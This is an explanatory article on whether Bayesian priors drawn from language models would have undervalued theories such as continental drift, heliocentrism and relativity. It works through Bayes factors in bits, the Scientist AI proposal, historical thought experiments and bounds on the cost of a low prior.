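# Whether a prior learned from text would have penalized past scientific revolutions

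## What a prior learned from text is

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a theory before considering a particular body of evidence. Scientists rarely write these numbers down, but any program that weighs theories by the rules of probability needs them. They can come from a large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. A prior obtained this way is a text-trained prior. Writing records what people believed when they wrote, and in some well-known periods of science most experts were wrong. A prior learned from the writing of such a period might therefore have given a low probability to the theory that scientists later accepted. How much this would have mattered depends on the later evidence.

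Three episodes make good test cases. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. Most geologists rejected continental drift until evidence from the sea floor convinced them in the 1960s. In 1840 the German anatomist Jakob Henle argued that living organisms cause contagious diseases, while many physicians blamed bad air. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch later supported this germ theory with experiments, and by 1884 Koch had identified the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, did not require an ether, and in 1919 British astronomers measured a bending of starlight that agreed with his general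 theory.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Suppose a geologist of the 1910s rates fixed continents as 1,024 times more probable than drifting ones. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) If those are the only two candidates, drift has a prior of 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. The geologist then learns that rock formations on opposite sides of an ocean match, and judges such a match eight times more probable if the continents were once together. That eight is the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the evidence is under one theory than under another. Bayes' rule turns the old odds into new ones by a single multiplication:

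posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The odds on drift rise from 1:1,024 to 1:128. The posterior, or the theory's probability given that evidence, is about 0.8%, and it becomes the prior for the next finding.

Adding is easier than multiplying, so it helps to count in bits. One bit is a factor of two in odds or probability, and ten bits make a factor of about a thousand. Drift starts ten bits behind, and each finding with a Bayes factor of eight wins back three of them. Here is the course of four such findings, on the assumption that each is independent of the others under either theory:

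| Findings so far | Bits for or against drift | Odds on drift | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 against | 1:1,024 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7 against | 1:128 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4 against | 1:16 | 6% |
| 3 | 1 against | 1:2 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 for | 4:1 | 80% |

If the starting odds came from a language model, the ten bits would measure how much less probable a new theory is than its established rival under a prior learned from text. Four findings of moderate strength are enough to reverse a penalty of that size, even though it looks severe when expressed as a percentage.

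### The probability of a sentence

A language model computes the probability of the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model does not store a list of theories with a probability for each. Suppose it gives "Continents" a probability of 1 in 65,536 as the first word of a text, then "move" 1 in 256, and then a full stop 1 in 4. In bits, these probabilities correspond to 16, 8 and 2, for a total of 26. This total is the sentence's surprisal, which is higher for less probable sentences. Perplexity expresses surprisal as an average per token. Here, 26 bits over three tokens is equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 400 for each token.

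Much of the 26-bit figure has nothing to do with whether continents move. Few texts open with the word "Continents", and a fuller statement of the theory would take more bits because it is longer. Context can also lower the figure, even in a passage that rejects the theory. After the words "Wegener's absurd notion is that", a good model would give "continents move" a fairly high probability.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) formalizes the distinction. It treats a body of text as the work of many speakers, each of whom chooses sentences based on their beliefs about the world and what they have already said. The probability of a text is its expected frequency in the collection, averaged over speakers' beliefs. The probability that the text is true is a separate quantity, but it also depends on opinion, because the formalism weights each possible world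 by how often contributors to the collection believe in it. If nine in ten geologists write as believers in fixed continents, the formalism assigns a 90% probability to continents being fixed.

A statement can be probable in text and still be false. Many people have written, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so a model will readily complete that sentence. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls false statements with a high likelihood in the training text imitative falsehoods, and its 817 questions are designed to draw them out of models. True statements with a low likelihood are just as common. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a plain factual statement, and hardly anyone has a reason to write that down.

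### Asking the model whether a theory is true

The alternative is to put the theory to the model as a question and look at the answer. *Are language models rational?* (2024) starts from the point that a model's internal probabilities concern the next token and not strength of belief. It then defines the model's credence in a claim as the probability of "Yes" after the question whether the claim is the case, and widens this to cover every form of assent. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) adds a correction for answers that are neither yes nor no:

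credence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The probabilities of "yes" and "no" both include synonyms. If a model puts 6% on yes-like answers, 54% on no-like answers and the remaining 40% on openings such as "Well", its credence is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54), or 10%.

Another way to estimate a model's prior is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. The system in *AutoDiscovery* (2025) samples a model's true-or-false answers about a hypothesis, shows the model the results of a test, and samples again. The shares of "true" answers before and after the test give estimates of the prior and posterior. The method is practical, but it is coarse for low probabilities, which revolutionary theories are likely to have. If the model gives thirty answers and all are "false", a flat starting assumption puts the estimated prior at 1 in 32, or about five bits against the hypothesis. A true penalty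 of ten or twenty bits would look the same.

For the Great Wall myth, stated credence is more accurate than text probability. Many writers have corrected the myth, so a model trained on their corrections can answer "No" to the direct question while still giving a high probability to the sentence that states it. In the years before a scientific revolution, such corrections are scarce or do not exist. A model trained only on that period's writing, with no further training as an assistant, would also treat the question as text to continue. Its "Yes" or "No" would predict what a writer of the time would have written next, so stated credence and text probability can both be wrong.

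Stated credences can also be inconsistent with one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that earlier work found that models' probability judgments break simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. A researcher may therefore get a different penalty by asking "Do continents drift?" than by asking "Are continents fixed?".

### Scientist AI and the source of its prior

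The question matters in practice because some researchers want to build AI that reasons over theories in this Bayesian way. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and co-authors described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They intend it to be non-agentic, meaning that it estimates what is true and pursues no goals of its own. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

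One part of the 2025 design generates causal theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Scientists could use the system for research, or it could act as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A bad prior would make the guardrail less reliable too, because a danger that only an unpopular theory predicts would barely raise the estimated risk.

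In the full design, however, the prior comes from a theory's description length rather than from a language model. Bengio and co-authors make the prior fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to state the theory in some chosen language, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The number of people who believe the theory does not affect its prior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep this approach in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They ask for a broad and neutral prior, such as one based on description length, and require it to give every causal model in its range a probability above zero. They also specify that the system should not start from a pre-trained language model.

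They also change how writing enters the system, through a step they call contextualization. It sorts the training data into facts, such as direct measurements and proofs, and communication acts, which record that a certain source claimed something. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example that the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while a system trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people making the claims. A 1920 textbook's claim that the continents are fixed would likewise be recorded as a fact about the textbook. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues conclude that the system need not accept the current scientific consensus as settled truth.

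That answers the simplest version of the worry, but the opinions of an era have other ways in:

- **The interim version.** The 2025 plan includes a short-term guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and the 2026 paper allows for experiments that start from a pre-trained one. Either could inherit a text-trained prior.
- **The language of description.** Bengio and co-authors call the choice of language an important question. In English, a theory gets shorter once it has succeeded. "Plate tectonics" is two words now, and in 1912 the same idea would have needed pages.
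- **The weight of testimony.** Records carry their source and date so that the system can judge how reliable each source is. A thousand respected geologists who all assert that continents are fixed would then count as evidence, and as far too much evidence if most of them were repeating one another.
- **The sorting itself.** The 2026 paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact. A sorter in 1600 might have filed the opposite. This would be the worst error of the four, because the system treats facts as observed, and a false one would push the true theory's probability to zero, where no later evidence could rescue it.

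Bengio, Richardson and colleagues guard against sorting errors by treating nearly everything except measurements, computations and proofs as mere claims. They accept that rare errors will get through and ask for checks on data quality. They also say the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad.

### Three ways to penalize a theory

People who worry that an AI would have "penalized" relativity may mean different kinds of failure, and fixing one may not fix the others.

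The AI might never produce the theory. An unconceived theory is one that nobody has formulated, so no text states it and there is nothing to rate. A careful reasoner can set aside some probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the theories formulated so far is true, but the catch-all makes no definite predictions and gives little guidance on where to look. Bengio and co-authors compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Their partial remedy is to give the system all the theories that humans have already proposed. The 2026 design goes further by requiring the system to consider whether each claim that appears in a communication act is true. This would have made the system consider continental drift once Wegener had published it, but would not have guaranteed that the system considered it any earlier.

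A system can also use separate parts to generate hypotheses and to rate them. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), a language model generates hypotheses in plain English about what makes a machine switch on, and a separate prior favors the shorter or simpler ones. In such a system, the text the language model learned from affects which hypotheses it generates but doesn't set their prior.

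When a prior includes a theory but gives it too low a probability, the size of that failure can be measured in bits. As long as the probability is above zero, a finite amount of evidence can make up the difference.

Slow updating is a fault in how the system handles evidence. If the odds moved by only one bit for each finding that should move them three, drift, ten bits behind, would need eleven findings to pull ahead instead of four. A system that updates this slowly has either misapplied Bayes' rule or got the Bayes factor wrong. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, address a related problem in AutoDiscovery, where the language model's prior stays fixed while evidence from earlier tests accumulates.

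Current models seem able to do Bayesian updating properly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested the common assumption that they can't, and found that with suitable tools they could already make complex updates in scientific work. It is less clear that their Bayes factors would be right, since a model may learn those from text too. Many geologists explained the matching fossils on either side of the Atlantic by land bridges that had since sunk. A model trained on their papers could have done the arithmetic correctly and still barely raised its probability for continental drift.

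## Thought experiments about models trained before a revolution

Many arguments about AI and scientific revolutions imagine a language model trained long ago and ask how it would have answered. The most detailed comes from two management scholars, Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*. They imagine a model in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the theory that the Earth goes around the Sun. The model is trained on everything published up to then, nearly all of which puts the Earth at the center, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the popular textbook of Johannes de Sacrobosco. Copernicus had published the Sun-centered theory in 1543, but Felin and Holweg expect the older texts to outweigh his book and anything else on Galileo's side. Because the model draws its words from patterns in this text and can't run experiments, they conclude that it would call Galileo's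 view "delusional and in no way grounded in science". They think it would more readily endorse the astrological writings of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were popular with educated readers.

Their other main example, powered flight before 1903, concerns more than language models. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird above 50 pounds can fly and concluded that humans never would. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded. The *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Felin and Holweg write of this record, "No rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight." A model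 trained on the same record would presumably also have predicted that flying machines were impossible.

Felin and Holweg use the term data-belief asymmetry for cases where a person's belief goes beyond the existing evidence or against it. Psychologists usually study such beliefs as biases, but Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on them, because people use them to decide which data to collect. The Wright brothers believed flight was possible and broke it into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering), which gave them specific things to test. Felin and Holweg argue that a system built to match its beliefs to existing data would never start such work.

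### Where the argument gets its force

The Galileo example concerns rating a theory rather than inventing one, since the Sun-centered theory was ninety years old by 1633. Its conclusion depends on Felin and Holweg's explicit premise that truth for a model is "solely statistical", so a claim counts as more true if it appears more often in the training text.

This confuses the probability of a text with credence in what it asserts. It also leaves open which texts to count. Suppose one book in 1,025 takes Copernicus's side. The odds are 1:1,024, and the penalty is ten bits. But a language model's output depends on the prompt, and a question in the technical Latin of working astronomers gives their writing more weight. If one in five of them was a Copernican, the odds are 1:4 and the penalty is two bits. Both proportions are invented, but the same library could produce either penalty, depending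 on the prompt.

The flight example relies on a different premise, that it only makes sense to test an idea you already believe in. Suppose an inventor in 1900 gave powered flight a 1% chance and thought success would be worth a thousand times the cost of trying. The expected return would be ten times the cost, so a perfectly symmetrical reasoner would start building. The Wright brothers didn't need more confidence than that to justify trying, though they may well have had it.

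The evidence against flight was also weaker than the list of names suggests. LeConte's birds fly on muscle power, so their weight limit is weak evidence about a machine with an engine. Felin and Holweg themselves point out that nobody knew which facts about birds were relevant. Much of the remaining case was the authority of Kelvin and Newcomb, and a reasoner who counted their opinions as strong evidence would have gotten the Bayes factor wrong, whatever the prior.

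Felin and Holweg admit that they chose flight "opportunistically", as a belief that looked deluded and turned out to be right. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also held beliefs that went beyond the evidence, but they were wrong. The probabilities in a prior must add up to one, so it can't assign a high probability to every unpopular idea.

### Two replies

Hunter (2024), in *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, answers that a model can take up a contrarian belief if asked to. Hunter asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and its answer was no. When Hunter told it to act as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, its output included the speculation that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles.

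This is a good answer to the charge that models can only repeat the consensus, but it helps less with the rating problem. The instruction changed the kind of writer the model imitated, and it would produce a defense of Copernicus, astrology or conscious tables equally easily. Choosing which of these ideas was worth testing would still require some other method.

Hunter also argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that learns to predict the next appropriate action could learn to experiment. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model unable to act on its surroundings can't generate new knowledge about them. Their disagreement is therefore partly about equipment, such as whether a 1633 model has only a library or also an assistant at a telescope.

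A post on the Vatican Observatory's website sides with Felin and Holweg, comparing the imagined model's verdict of "delusional" with the Inquisition's judgment that the Sun-centered theory was "foolish and absurd in philosophy". The comparison can also support the opposite argument, that humans defer to the accumulated literature too, since the people who found the theory absurd were educated and could have looked through a telescope.

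### Whether the evidence favored Galileo

Historians of astronomy have cast considerable doubt on Felin and Holweg's assumption that a good reasoner in 1633 would have sided with Galileo. In 1588 Brahe had published a rival to both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. It gives the planets the same apparent motions as Copernicus's system. When Galileo's telescope showed that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, this counted heavily against Ptolemy's system, but Brahe's and Copernicus's both predicted it, so the Bayes factor between those two was one, or zero bits of evidence.

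The stars counted against Copernicus. If the Earth moves around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could detect it, so Copernicans said that the stars were extremely far away. But stars also seemed to have measurable widths, and a distant object that looks wide must be very large. The distance cancels out of the calculation:

star's true width / width of Earth's orbit = star's apparent width / yearly shift

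If a star looks one arcminute wide (a sixtieth of a degree) and shifts by less than one arcminute as the Earth circles the Sun, it must be wider than the Earth's orbit, which is more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. In Brahe's system the Earth stays still, so the stars should not shift in this way, and they could be near and of ordinary size.

In 1624 Galileo replied that stars look much smaller through a telescope. Graney (2012), in *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo*, explains that this failed because the telescope also made the search for parallax more sensitive, by a similar factor. If the apparent width and the largest shift that could escape notice both fall to a tenth, their ratio is unchanged, and the stars must still be enormous. Graney (2018), in *Of Mites and Men*, describes a better answer from Kepler, who said that Brahe was looking only at sizes and should have considered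 speeds, since a motionless Earth requires the whole sky to turn around it every day. No one knew how large a star could be or how fast it could move, so the weight of each argument was a matter of judgment.

The objection lasted for decades. In 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli published 126 arguments about the Earth's motion. *Structure de l'univers* (2015) counts 49 for Copernicus and 77 against. A model that took those numbers as odds would penalize Copernicus by only about two-thirds of a bit. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (Graney, 2011) stresses that Riccioli didn't decide by counting. He thought most of the arguments on both sides were inconclusive and based his decision on two: the size of the stars, and the absence of any sign that the Earth was spinning, such as a sideways drift in a projectile's path.

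The stars' apparent widths turned out to be an illusion. Light spreads as it passes through a small telescope, so a point looks like a disk, but astronomers of the time did not know this. A later historian dismissed Brahe's argument because stars have no such width. The response in an encyclopedia of 1836 was to agree and ask, "what would you have answered *then*". Graney reprints the passage in *Riccioli Measures the Stars* (2010).

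A model that rated Brahe above Copernicus in 1633 could therefore have been weighing the evidence properly. Its posterior would have been wrong because the measurements were misleading, and no choice of prior fully protects against that. Ptolemy is a better test, because a model that only counted texts would still have preferred him in 1633, more than twenty years after the telescope had shown the phases of Venus. That would have been a failure to weigh the evidence properly, as Felin and Holweg's premise predicts.

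### Rediscovering relativity

Other thought experiments are about whether a model could have produced a theory that didn't yet exist. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities (*DeepMind CEO*, The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that independent researchers have already tried versions of the test.

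The result depends heavily on the cutoff date. Einstein had his central idea in 1907: a person falling freely feels no gravity, and a person in an accelerating box can't tell the acceleration from gravity. He had published this idea, now called the equivalence principle, by 1911. A model with Hassabis's cutoff could learn it from Einstein's own papers, though it would still need to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until 1915. A 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder because the model would also have to come up with the idea itself.

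Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had proposed a more general version a year earlier in *The Einstein Test*, as a test of superintelligence. By May 2026, the proposal included a detailed procedure. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time could not solve, without hinting at which clues mattered. The system can ask for experiments, and human assistants supply the results if the equipment of the period could have produced them. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

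The access to experiments answers one of Felin and Holweg's complaints. But a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish a system that never generated the idea of special relativity from one that generated it in the first hour and rejected it after rating its probability at one in a million. The committee also picks only from breakthroughs, where the established view was overturned. This would favor a system that contradicted every textbook, and the test would not show how often that system was wrong. Adding some cases in which challengers to the established view were mistaken would fix this.

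*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that current language models are structurally incapable of the abduction that produced the physical assumptions behind Einstein's general relativity. Abduction, one of three kinds of reasoning distinguished by the philosopher Charles Peirce, proposes a new explanation for something surprising. The other two are induction, which finds a general rule in many examples, and deduction, which works out what follows from a rule. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, and thinks that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory.

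Part of the argument is that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce. Experiments had confirmed that gravitational and inertial mass are equal to within about one part in a billion, and the one known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy also thinks that a model needs a simulated physical world to do what Einstein did when he imagined how it would feel to stand in the accelerating box.

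The argument is weak where it concludes, from how Einstein did it, that no text-trained system could do it. Einstein explained the box to his readers in words, so the idea can be expressed in words even if he didn't find it through them. Zahavy also reports that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through fields. Both theories were in the textbooks, and Zahavy accepts that an AI might notice such a contradiction. A system could search for contradictions between books without an error in the data to prompt it.

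The claim that accurate prediction need not lead to the right law has better evidence. Zhang describes a study by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. It learned from orbits rather than text, so the result is about induction in general.

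Zahavy also raises the problem that a system that rates shorter theories higher might keep Newton's theory and add the planet Vulcan, because one extra planet takes less space to describe than curved spacetime. A prior based on description length, such as Scientist AI's, would have this problem. The system could still come to favor curved spacetime as searches failed to find Vulcan, provided that curved spacetime was among the theories it was considering.

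Zahavy suggests that inventive systems may need strong convictions about how the world ought to be, citing Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the Sun. In his newsletter, The Ruffian, Ian Leslie adds the example of Faraday, whose Christian faith led him to expect a unity among the forces of nature. Leslie describes these convictions as guides to explanations that can't be found in the data. But Kepler and Faraday lived among books of Neoplatonism and theology that contained such convictions. A model trained on all the literature of their time, rather than only its science, would have had the same material.

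### Obedient students

In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf (2025) attributes the problem to temperament. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building "very obedient students", and that a breakthrough needs someone willing to ask whether everyone is wrong. His example is Copernicus, who went against what Wolf calls "all his training dataset".

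Texts written before a scientific revolution can already contain its central idea. In the preface to his 1543 book, Copernicus named ancient writers who had believed that the Earth moves, and said that reading them had encouraged him to consider it. The idea was unpopular, but it was present, though rare, in the texts available to him. Even a narrower set of texts may leave traces of the idea in a model. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models (2026)* reports that a small model trained only on Earth-centered texts occasionally produced statements close to the idea of a moving Earth.

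Obedience may also have less to do with text than Wolf's comparison implies. Developers train assistants to be helpful and agreeable after the model has learned from its texts, and they could train for something else. Wolf partly accepts this by calling for better incentives and a new benchmark that would test a model on a recent discovery it could not have read about. The failure that worries Wolf is mainly that the model never produces the question.

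Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, think the hard part of discovery is judging which new idea will be worth the effort, rather than producing ideas. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", they write, citing recent mathematical results, including OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, as evidence that AI can make unexpected choices. Good physicists have a feeling for which ideas are worth pursuing but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and find AI examples of the first two but none of the third.

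They attribute part of this to training, which they say teaches language models to notice when a field disagrees and to move toward the center. But revolutionary work looks wrong to the experts of its day, and they would like systems that can stay "obsessed" with an unpopular idea for years, as Einstein was with relativity. In probabilistic terms, moving toward the center means treating the experts' disagreement as evidence, and here too that evidence can get too much weight when experts copy their opinions from one another.

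Shalyt and colleagues name two causes, next-token prediction and training on human ratings, which have different effects. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, including the low ones. If one treatise in a thousand is Copernican, the best-scoring model gives Copernican arguments about one chance in a thousand. Training on human ratings can make that chance much lower if the raters prefer conventional answers, and so can a setting that always selects the most probable next word. A researcher who wanted the rare ideas could leave out both and sample many times. A program outside the model could also provide persistence by giving each unpopular idea its own long investigation.

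### What an imagined model can settle

Thought experiments can show what a conclusion depends on. Changing 1911 to 1906, or giving the 1633 model a telescope, is easy and can reverse the expected result. Shalyt and colleagues suggest giving an AI an artificial world with hidden laws, a variation that could become a real experiment. If the AI found simple theories there and rediscovered relativity from old texts, but still made no comparable advance in present-day physics, the obstacle might be the physics that remains to be discovered.

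These thought experiments can't measure how large the penalty would have been, because whoever imagines a model from 1633 also makes up its answers, knowing that Galileo turned out to be right. Felin and Holweg expect the model to call Galileo delusional, so they write that answer for it. Someone with a higher opinion of language models could instead write a thoughtful answer about the phases of Venus.

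The Galileo example also leaves out evidence found after the trial. Astronomers kept observing, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel announced a reliable parallax of about a third of an arcsecond for the star 61 Cygni. A system still receiving evidence would have had that measurement, and whether it changed its answer would have depended on how improbable it had initially considered the Sun-centered theory.

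## How much evidence a low prior costs

A low prior delays the acceptance of a true theory, but for a system that follows Bayes' rule, the total prediction error added by the delay is limited. The limit depends only on the prior and exists as long as the prior is above zero. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. It applies to any Bayesian mixture, which is a system that averages the predictions of many theories, weighted by their current probabilities. The question-answering part of Scientist AI would be such a system.

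### The most a low prior can cost

The system's loss on each observation is the surprisal, log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the system gave to what happened. These losses add up over successive observations, as they do over the tokens of a sentence.

The mixture's probability for a whole record of observations is a sum over its theories, where each w is a theory's prior:

P(record | mixture) = w₁ × P(record | theory 1) + w₂ × P(record | theory 2) + …

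None of these terms can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true theory's own term:

P(record | mixture) ≥ w × P(record | true theory)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication by w into an addition:

mixture's total loss ≤ true theory's total loss + log2(1/w)

A system that gives the true theory a prior of 1 in 1,024 therefore loses at most ten bits more in total than a system that used the true theory from the start, however many observations the record contains. The bound holds wherever the observations come from. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the same bound for machine learning.

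*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* cites a related limit on the errors in the predicted probabilities. If the true theory is on the list, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. For a prior w of one in a million, that is about 14. A prediction that is off by 50 percentage points has a squared error of 0.25, so the expected number of predictions that bad is at most about 55, however long the system runs.

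Suppose a new theory starts 20 bits behind its established rival, at odds of about one to a million. The new theory is true and predicts each of a series of findings with certainty, while the rival gives each finding a probability of 1 in 16. Each finding then shifts the odds toward the new theory by four bits.

| Findings so far | Odds on the new theory | Its probability | Mixture's total loss, in bits |
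|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 1 | 1:65,536 | 0.002% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1:4,096 | 0.02% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 1:256 | 0.4% | 12.0 |
| 4 | 1:16 | 6% | 15.9 |
| 5 | 1:1 | 50% | 19.0 |
| 6 | 16:1 | 94% | 19.9 |
| 7 | 256:1 | 99.6% | 20.0 |

The mixture predicts almost as badly as the old theory for the first four findings, and almost as well as the new one from the seventh onward. With a penalty of 40 bits, or odds of a trillion to one against the new theory, the two theories would have reached even odds at the tenth finding instead of the fifth, because squaring the odds against a theory only doubles the evidence it needs.

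The bound is in bits of evidence, not years, so it limits how often a system will predict badly but not how long it can favor a false theory. Five findings might take a month, or half a century if they come once a decade. While two theories make the same predictions, a mixture of them predicts equally well whichever one it favors. Copernicus's system and Brahe's both predicted the phases of Venus, so observing them could not help decide between the two, and the decisive measurement of stellar parallax came more than two centuries after Brahe published.

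It also allows the whole loss to fall on a single observation. If two theories first disagree about whether a certain experiment will explode, a system that favors the wrong theory can lose all 20 bits at once. If the system is used as a guardrail, that one mistake could matter more than thousands of correct predictions.

### Evidence that is worth less than it seems

The table assumes that the findings are independent. Suppose instead that they are matching fossils on two sides of an ocean, and that the established theory explains the first match by a land bridge that later sank. Once the theory includes the bridge, further matches are hardly surprising. If the first fossil is worth four bits and each later one only one, a system that counts the evidence correctly will put the new theory at even odds at the seventeenth fossil instead of the fifth.

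Doubt about the data can have a larger effect. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes witnesses at a police lineup. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It adds a 1% chance that the police ran the lineup so badly that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% probable. After the first few, each additional witness lowers the probability, because a biased lineup is more likely than a fair one to produce unanimous agreement. Even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

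The same reasoning applies to a scientific instrument. If a hidden fault would produce the new theory's findings even when the old theory is true, the old theory always has at least that chance of explaining them:

largest possible Bayes factor ≈ 1 / probability of such a fault

A 1% chance of a fault limits the evidence from the instrument to a Bayes factor of about 100, or 6.6 bits. In the 20-bit example, the first three findings would supply nearly all of those 6.6 bits, and a thousand more from the same instrument would add almost nothing. Three instruments built on different principles, each with its own 1% risk, could together supply just under 20 bits. Repeating an experiment may therefore add little support for an improbable theory, even when a different kind of experiment could make the theory credible.

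Particle physicists apply a penalty of this sort on purpose. By convention, they claim a discovery only at five sigma, where background noise alone would produce an effect at least as large no more than about 3 times in 10 million. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues that the threshold should depend on how surprising the claim is, and suggests three sigma for the production of single top quarks, which the standard theory predicts, five for the Higgs boson, and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. Thresholds are high partly because errors in the equipment are hard to estimate. If physicists have underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and noise would produce it about 20,000 times more often.

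In 2011 the OPERA team in Italy reported that neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a significance of about six sigma. Most physicists suspected a fault, and the team traced the result mainly to a badly connected fiber-optic cable. In this case, a heavy prior penalty on a claim that contradicted relativity led physicists to the right answer.

Sigma levels do not convert directly into bits, because a Bayes factor also depends on what the new theory predicts. Lyons gives the example of an experiment in which the old theory predicts one event and the new one predicts ten. If ten events appear, that is a five-sigma result against the old theory, and it favors the new theory by about 20 bits. If the experiment runs ten times longer, the predictions become 10 and 100. Observing 31 events is again a five-sigma result against the old theory, but it favors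 the old theory by about 27 bits, since 31 is much further from 100 than from 10. A system that learned from papers to treat "five sigma" as a fixed amount of support would wrongly count the second result as strong evidence for the new theory.

### Theories that are not on the list

The bound does not protect a theory that the system has left out, because its prior is zero, and zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates this with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a clean kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one. If the inspector began with even odds, a careless kitchen is now more than three million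 times more probable than a clean one. Then the inspector realizes that the test strips themselves might be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. The results are 3,125 times more probable under this explanation than under a careless kitchen, but standard Bayesian updating has no way to add it.

The usual remedy is to include a catch-all. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended this in 1970, but advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. In 1992 John Earman described how it could supply priors for new theories. Each new theory is "shaved off" from the catch-all and takes some of its probability, so the older theories keep theirs. Earman worried that later theories would get less and less, until a new one had "not much of a fighting chance". If the catch-all starts with 10% and every new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 5% and the tenth gets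 about 0.01%. The tenth theory would start about nine bits behind the first only because someone thought of it later.

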